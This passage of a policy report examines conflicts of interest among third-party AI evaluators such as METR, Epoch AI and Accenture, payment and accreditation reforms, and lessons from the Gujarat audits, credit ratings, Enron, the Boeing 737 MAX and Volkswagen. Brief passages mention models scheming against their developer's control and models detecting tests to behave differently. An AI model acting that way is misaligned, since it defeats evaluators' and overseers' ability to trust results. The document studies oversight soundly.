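Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many of the speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted such protection. Deb Raji, an AI auditor, said that one barrier auditors face is the lack of protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covers security testing of software but needs to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs. Otherwise, a researcher who shows that a model discriminates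 could have less protection than one who breaks into the same system. Geiger also said that real examples of research deterred by legal fears would help the case for reform. Such cases are hard to document because the research often never takes place.

Researchers also need to know whom to tell when they find a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had found ways to extract personal information from a model's training data and to steal part of a commercial model. He said conventional security testing has rules about whom to inform and when, but he had no comparable procedure for AI. A flaw in a model can affect every company that builds products on it, so telling the developer may not be enough. A safe harbour could require researchers to follow an agreed procedure, which would give companies time to fix flaws and researchers a clear way to show good faith.

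A safe harbour would help researchers check claims about what customers can do with a model without first negotiating with its developer. It would not have given them the evidence missing from METR's November reports, which no outsider could have obtained by testing a public product.

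## Who pays evaluators, and what else ties them to developers?

METR accepts no payment for its reviews of Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access. An unpaid evaluator can therefore still have a lot to lose. An evaluator is captured when its judgement serves the organisation it assesses, or its own political superiors, instead of the people who rely on its findings. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious choice.

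### How capture happens

Fees are the most familiar tie between evaluators and developers. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million for each yearly assessment of a developer, and the developer has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. On average, the evaluator can expect nine more assessments, worth $9 million. If a harsh report cut the yearly chance of renewal to 60%, the evaluator could expect only one and a half more, so the report would cost it about $7.5 million. This pressure exists even if no payment depends on the findings, so a ban on such payments, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, leaves most of it in place.

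Access to models can tie evaluators to developers, as payment can. An evaluator known for testing models before release will lose much of its standing if a developer stops sending them.

Owning shares in a developer gives an evaluator a direct interest in its success. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some people who can test general-purpose AI models will come from AI companies and will usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. A developer can also own part of the evaluator.

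As at government institutes, staff who move between the two sides may trust old colleagues too readily or avoid embarrassing a future employer.

Capture can also happen when nobody stands to gain. Evaluators and developers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may come to regard the same risks as serious and the same precautions as adequate. An evaluator may adopt the developer's definition of a risk. If it checks only whether a model has crossed the company's own threshold, it can do that well without ever asking whether the threshold is set at the right level.

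These ties are reasons to examine a finding more closely, but they don't prove it wrong. They also vary a good deal between evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it gets from developers | What it could lose by annoying one |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Model access and usage credits, but no fees | Early access and help with its reviews |
| Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | OpenAI's money to build the test | Funding for later tests |
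| Scale AI | Payment for training data | A customer for that data |
| Accenture | Anthropic's money for evaluation, and a joint consulting business | Both |

### METR's free credits

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. The tokens are valuable because long test runs can cost hundreds of dollars each, as UK AISI's did. METR also uses them for research and engineering, so they are more like a general subsidy than a sample supplied for testing.

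If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens, METR could use its donors' money to buy access to models on public sale, but it can't buy access to unreleased models. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three, done without any company involvement, all covered models that anyone can download from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's evaluations of American models have therefore all involved the developer, although METR could have tested many of those models after release without asking.

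Refusing fees still removes an important source of pressure, because METR would not have to dismiss staff for lack of income if a developer stopped cooperating. It also makes METR dependent on donors, which raises other questions.

### FrontierMath and the questions OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce the core problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in the dispute over o3. Epoch AI made this public only around the time OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI later said that its contract had restricted what it could disclose, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

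OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems for independent tests. An oral promise is hard for outsiders to verify. Even if OpenAI kept it, the company could learn from the problems which kinds of mathematics to work on.

Developers have good reason to fund difficult tests, because they need them and few others will pay for them. Keeping OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret did more damage than the funding itself, because readers of the early results had no reason to ask how much of the test OpenAI had seen. Even so, Epoch AI later published a much lower score for the released o3 than OpenAI had advertised. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's money did not decide what Epoch AI reported, although it doesn't show what Epoch AI would have done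 with a larger contract at stake.

### Testers with something else to sell

Some commercial testers also sell other products to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* notes that Scale AI, which ranks models on its own private tests, has sold training data to customers including OpenAI and Cohere. Such a company has an incentive to choose questions that suit its customers' models. The article suggests that these companies separate the two businesses with internal barriers, as banks do, and disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank. Disclosure would take little work. Internal barriers are harder for outsiders to check, and they would not stop evaluators from preferring the style of answer that their company's data trains models to give.

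Security firms such as Irregular also need paying clients, and a firm that depends on a few large developers has reason to keep them happy. But if it misses something serious, it becomes less useful to them and to everyone else. It can also be hard to tell which result a developer would prefer. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra calls for costly safeguards but also makes the product look powerful, so Irregular's more cautious finding about hardened targets may have both helped and hurt the company.

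An evaluator's incentives change if its client wants to use the model. Booz Allen, for example, evaluates AI systems for its clients. A buyer wants to hear about faults before signing a contract, so the evaluator has a reason to look for them. But a buyer usually can't give the evaluator an unreleased model or the developer's internal documents, and may keep the results to itself.

### Accenture's two kinds of business with Anthropic

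On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make the models misbehave, assessing whether they act as Anthropic intends, and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Spread evenly, that would be $200 million a year from each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

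The $1 billion is an expected figure and covers more than fees, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. But Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it was paying because neither arrangement existed yet.

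Accenture was already an important business partner of Anthropic's. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies would form the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt its Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and the two companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design AI products for clients. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what was then its largest deployment, according to TechInformed. Stanciuc reported that it was still the largest when Anthropic announced the evaluation deal.

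The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the Accenture deal. Its signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. The letter does not define "significant", but a consulting practice built around Claude is hard to describe any other way, so the deal fails this condition. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for large companies to use, it would be criticising a product that its parent company is paid to install.

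Accenture is very large, so it could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work more easily than a small firm could. It also doesn't depend on a single developer, because it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But the OpenAI partnership also gives it a commercial interest in one of Anthropic's main rivals.

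Anthropic also competes with Accenture. In May 2026 it set up a company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to install its models in medium-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture had about $1.5 billion in committed capital and competes directly with the largest consulting firms. In principle, this gives Accenture a reason to be too harsh on Anthropic. But Accenture still isn't neutral, because it also has reasons to be too kind, and outsiders can't tell which are stronger.

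Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI will improve its evaluations. This is probably true, but Accenture gained much of that knowledge by selling and installing AI, which makes the conflict of interest harder to avoid. Letting Faculty control what it publishes and not tying its staff's pay to Claude sales would reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but Accenture's management would still be responsible for both businesses.

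### Are some evaluators too close to effective altruism?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Some of its donors give large sums for work on catastrophic risks from AI, including to organisations that evaluate models. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (September 2026) that critics had singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties both to the movement and to the companies they would police.

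These are separate charges, and they involve opposite errors. An evaluator too close to a developer might play down a danger, while one convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe might exaggerate it, which would not normally please the developer. Evidence that METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money does little to answer the second charge.

METR's reply dealt mainly with developers, and said that it takes no funding from frontier companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer if he was not already discussing the board seat during the investigation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Companies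 and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the major developers are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's published findings are better evidence about its outlook. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but questioned whether the company's models were still below its warning threshold. These findings don't suggest a strong tendency either to alarm the public or to please Anthropic. But outlook also affects which questions an evaluator chooses. An organisation worried about AI escaping human control may measure that risk very carefully and spend little time on fraud or discrimination.

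*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) connects the two charges through the donors, arguing that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity he places within the movement. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

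Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their investments into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. The comparison with oil is only partly convincing. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could lose money if an evaluator found its models dangerous, but someone who pays for research into AI catastrophes presumably also wants to know about such dangers. Outsiders can't tell which interest matters more to a particular donor, and they can't even ask unless evaluators disclose who their donors are and what those donors own.

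Bak-Coleman quotes a useful test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of any possible conflict, then ask whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. But METR's staff have to answer that question themselves, and people are bad at judging how their own friendships look to strangers.

### What AEF-1 requires

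The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, is a group of twelve organisations that evaluate or study AI. The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce dates the standard to 4 December 2025 and also describes it as a checklist on its *Governance* page.

To meet AEF-1, an evaluator must be free of the developer's organisational and financial control, and must clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest. The evaluator must say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns a stake in the evaluator, but AEF-1 does not forbid these ties.

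The forum's letter names three early adopters. Transluce applied AEF-1 to an evaluation concerned with mental health, METR used it for its joint report on four companies, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio included it in its principles. All three are evaluators, so a developer that dislikes the standard can still hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. It misses someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission. He also objects that the checklist would miss shares held by an evaluator's sister and does not address donors'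 investments in AI companies.

His examples come from real evaluations. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another METR staff member had left OpenAI shortly before working on the joint report that covered the company, and the checklist for that report did not include this.

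The first example is less damning than it sounds, because METR disclosed the job talks itself, even though the checklist question did not require it to. Bak-Coleman refers readers to those disclosures. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the talks, and a less scrupulous evaluator could give the same "No" and disclose nothing more. Adding two questions, one about the past four years and one about current job talks, would fix most of this problem.

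An evaluator part-owned by a developer's competitor is a harder problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would assess its models, safeguards or monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment to continue. The fear is that Goodfire might be too hard on its investor's rival, or that confidential information might reach Anthropic. Bak-Coleman reports no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

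American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let staff with such ties explain technical details while others decide the conclusions. This is harder when the whole organisation has the tie, as Goodfire may.

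Past collaboration can create a conflict of interest even where no shares or jobs are involved, as with Apollo Research, another of the four assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control. Apollo had previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Its staff are well qualified as a result, but they may find it awkward to conclude that methods they helped to test have failed. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least be able to see what it could not check.

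### Should someone else choose and pay?

A developer that chooses its evaluator can get a favourable result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a serious danger in a model, and their errors are independent. There is about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of them would miss it, so a developer that could predict which one from their methods could usually get a clean report. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, the chance of missing the danger would be 30%.

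Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

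A pooled fund would greatly reduce any one developer's influence over evaluators. If four companies contributed equally and one left over a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, whereas an evaluator that the company paid directly might lose all of its income. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund and provide the initial money. That is practical, but the developers could then influence the rules on who counts as a qualified evaluator before the fund paid anyone.

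The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes giving this role to a federal body. The body would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers and assign an evaluator to each audit. This goes further than a voluntary fund because the government would also oversee the evaluators. But developers would choose whether to take part and pay, so those with the most to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave them a reason to join.

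A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but it would need legislation and give the government more power over evaluators. The federation acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of party politics. Given the White House's influence over CAISI, a clearinghouse might free evaluators from developers but expose them to pressure from whoever is president. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's leaders, published reasons for each assignment and a levy rate set in law would make interference harder.

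Neutral assignment is also limited by a shortage of qualified people. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and fewer still can study a developer's internal monitoring. Picking at random from a long list could select an evaluator that is independent but lacks the necessary skills. A clearinghouse could instead choose among the few qualified evaluators and let the developer object only on the grounds of a specific conflict of interest. Rotation has a similar drawback, since each new evaluator has to spend weeks learning how the company works.

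None of these payment reforms guarantees access. A developer could pay its levy on time and still answer questions slowly or send an old version of the model. A fund would need to make cooperation a condition of membership and report publicly when a company failed to cooperate.

### Shares, jobs and the choice of question

A ban on owning shares in developers is easy to explain, but it would exclude some of the best-qualified people until they could sell their shares. A narrower rule could bar them only from evaluating their former employer or its direct competitors until they had sold. Relatives' shares and donors' investments are harder to ban because the evaluator doesn't control them, but an evaluator can ask about them and publish the answers.

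Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The protocols for OpenAI's November pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A year away from frontier models would leave someone out of date, because the field changes every few months. It would be much less burdensome to require anyone who begins discussing a job with a developer to stop evaluating that developer immediately. This rule would have applied to METR's staff member in the autumn, who was not covered by a ban on holding both jobs at once.

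Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably gain work from a larger auditing industry but would also have to submit to the nonprofit's oversight. The nonprofit could repeat a sample of tests and read the evidence behind them, including confidential evidence. That might catch an evaluator whose staff had no financial ties to the developer but had gradually adopted its point of view.

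They also propose that auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. This is the most direct remedy for dependence on a developer's definitions of risk. For instance, when Anthropic says that a model falls short of its threshold for biological weapons, the auditor could report separately on whether the model gives "significant help" in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could still apply its narrower reading, but readers would know how that reading affected the conclusion.

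## What has kept inspectors honest in other industries?

Proposals to let someone other than the developer choose and pay AI evaluators are based mostly on argument. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, partly because there is little evidence about how the alternatives work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

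### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution in its air and wastewater. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

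Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average.
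- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had the engineers recheck a sample of plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

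The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. Better incentives changed how the same firms behaved, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mainly in water pollution. Its size depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

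The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

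The trial can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant under the new system got all of it. The sample was too small to test each part separately. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped when the bonuses began. But this compares one year with another, so something else might also have changed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

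*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the trial's funders, also describes an experiment with government inspections. Retired staff of the regulator doubled inspections from two to four a year per plant. They found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and any penalty. More tests of AI models might also have little effect if a bad result has no consequences.

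Gujarat's old system already included accreditation and rotation, which several authors have proposed for AI evaluators. These measures did not prevent false reports when plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody checked the readings. This is probably the trial's most useful lesson for AI, though the two settings differ in important ways.

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected organisations | 473 plants in the trial | A small number of developers |
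| Available inspectors | 42 audit firms in 2009 | A few specialist groups and government institutes |
| Pace of change | Much the same plant from year to year | New models every few weeks |
| Pass mark | A legal limit for each pollutant | Thresholds that developers mostly write themselves |

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. That limits random assignment and makes occasional rechecks a weaker deterrent. If 20% of work is rechecked at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while an evaluator who publishes three misleading reports has only a 49% chance. To deter misconduct as well, a scheme for AI would have to recheck a much larger share of the work.

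It would also have to give the second team the same version of the model and the same confidential evidence. That team could then repeat a hacking test much as the engineers repeated a pollution reading. This would not work for a judgement that catastrophic risk is low, because there is no reading to compare. The reform's effects might fade even in Gujarat, where the trial lasted two years. The researchers warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

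### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower or bank that issues a bond usually pays for the rating that investors rely on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages and other loans into complex securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several agencies for preliminary views and hire the agency whose view was most favourable, so a strict agency risked losing the fee. When American house prices fell, many securities with the highest ratings proved far riskier than the ratings implied.

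Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support this account. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, one that issued ratings and one that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

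In 2008, credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require issuers to pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then keep its fee even if the issuer disliked the rating, but the issuer could still go elsewhere next time. An AI developer can similarly choose among evaluators, even those that charge no fee.

The history of credit ratings also weakens the argument that reputation will keep an evaluator honest. A few large agencies dominated the market, and each had a valuable reputation to protect. But an overly generous rating can look accurate for years, until bad conditions expose many of them at once. Reassuring forecasts about AI have the same weakness. If an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is 10%, there is a 73% chance that three years will pass without one, and the evaluator will appear to have been right.

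AI developers usually don't need a favourable evaluation to sell their products. Many countries, by contrast, have written credit ratings into financial regulation, so a good rating is valuable to the issuer whether or not investors believe it. If governments or insurers start to require favourable evaluations, developers will have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Enron and the auditors' auditor

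Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was afraid of losing this income, and its auditors had to judge arrangements that its consultants had helped to design.

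The same problem can arise in much smaller businesses. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits of AI, cites a study of private stations that test cars' emissions. Stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standards.

Enron accounted for less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion. The firm could have survived losing Enron, but the partners who ran the account had much more at stake. Accenture could also survive losing Anthropic's work, but Andersen's example suggests that a firm's size offers limited protection unless the people doing the evaluation are also secure.

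In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

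The board's inspections give outsiders a view of auditors' work that they lacked before Enron. But inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for carelessness and for following procedures without looking for wider problems. Brundage and colleagues also note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public often expects an audit to rule out fraud, though auditors promise only "reasonable assurance".

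The restriction on selling other services would be easy to apply to AI evaluators. An oversight board would be harder to copy. Financial inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting rules, but according to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't write down what would make a model pass or fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

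A board for AI could still check whether an evaluator ran the tests it described, kept proper records and disclosed its financial ties, but it could rarely say that the evaluator's conclusion was wrong. Evaluators might then concentrate on the paperwork the board could check, a habit inspectors have criticised in financial auditors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the plane as safe in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees it had authorised to act on its behalf.

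These employees did not always tell the FAA what they knew, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013, one of them agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and effects on pilot training. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

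Boeing also withheld a worrying flight-simulator result. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

Pressure at work helps explain the silence. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of the authorised employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared the consequences of reporting safety concerns. Before the FAA certified the plane, its investigations of other Boeing programmes had already found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on some other safety questions.

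The Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 had enough access to see the danger, but the warning never reached anyone outside the company. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer needs both access and a protected way to report outside the company. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed than Boeing's employees were, because it can publish its analysis. But CAISI can't stop a release, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify a plane or ground it.

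Boeing was free to classify its own software and did not list MCAS as critical to safety, a label that would have brought more scrutiny. AI developers similarly judge their models against their own safety thresholds. An outside inspector who accepts the company's classification may never examine the most dangerous part of the system.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of a plane it had first approved in 1967, so it mainly reviewed what had changed. Boeing's engineers treated MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as a separate addition and did not adequately study how a fault in it would affect other systems and the pilots. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) uses the 737 MAX crashes to argue for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Auditors might examine a model along with its tools, filters and monitoring, and do so again after each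 update, even when the developer describes it as minor.

Certifying an aircraft takes many months, but Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The House committee investigating the plane's two crashes took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were flawed, so giving the FAA more time to apply the same rules would not have been enough. In 2020, Congress changed the law to limit manufacturers' certification of their own safety-critical systems and to give whistleblowers more protection. AI evaluators who check only whether a developer followed its own policy could similarly miss dangers that the policy doesn't address.

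### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, in a study commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a laboratory because their software detected the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test.

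The researchers found the excess emissions without Volkswagen's help but did not know the cause. After they published their results in 2014, California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency investigated. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat, but only after the regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its next diesel models.

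Outsiders can test released AI models in much the same way, as Epoch AI did with o3. Like Volkswagen's cars, models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but models may learn to do this during training without anyone intending it. Testers can expose both kinds of behaviour by using realistic conditions that the maker did not expect.

A closed model is harder to test than a car because it stays on the developer's computers. The people who tested the Jetta had the whole car, and Volkswagen could not change it between drives. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators sometimes find that a company has updated a model during a test or, when its servers were overloaded, substituted a weaker version without notice. A developer can also see which account is sending the questions, so it could give a known evaluator a better version than other customers.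 Evaluators can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and repeating their tests over several weeks. Models that anyone can download avoid the problem, since the tester controls the copy.

Outsiders can't run the equivalent of a road test on an AI model that its developer uses only internally, because they can't buy it. Even when a model is on public sale, the result may be harder to act on than a road test's. Anyone could understand what it meant for a car to emit 15 times the legal limit. If outsiders find that a model is much better at hacking than its developer said, they have shown that the claim was wrong, but there is no agreed limit on how good at hacking a model may be.

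## Must developers submit to evaluation and act on the result?

Few AI evaluators are backed by regulators like those who made Volkswagen admit to cheating on emissions tests. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a developer to let an outsider evaluate a frontier model, though Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The most ambitious American proposal has not become law, and the White House has accepted a promise instead of a legal requirement. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and its code of practice usually calls for outsiders to take part.

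| Measure | Who must be evaluated | By whom | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | The developer and, under the code, usually an outsider too | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Act in force, code voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, but large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Developer's choice | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
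| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Developer's choice | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor | Fines | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Large developers, with extra duties for the largest | An independent auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill, in committee as of September 2026 |
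| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | None | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

### Europe's two exceptions

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It leaves open who does the evaluating. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions:

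- The model is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days.

A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

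The first exception is somewhat circular, because a developer has to judge how safe its model is before it knows whether an outsider must check that judgement. A company that underestimates its model's risks may wrongly conclude that no outside test is necessary. The second exception is practical because few people do this work, but a developer that offers little time or poor access may also have trouble finding an evaluator.

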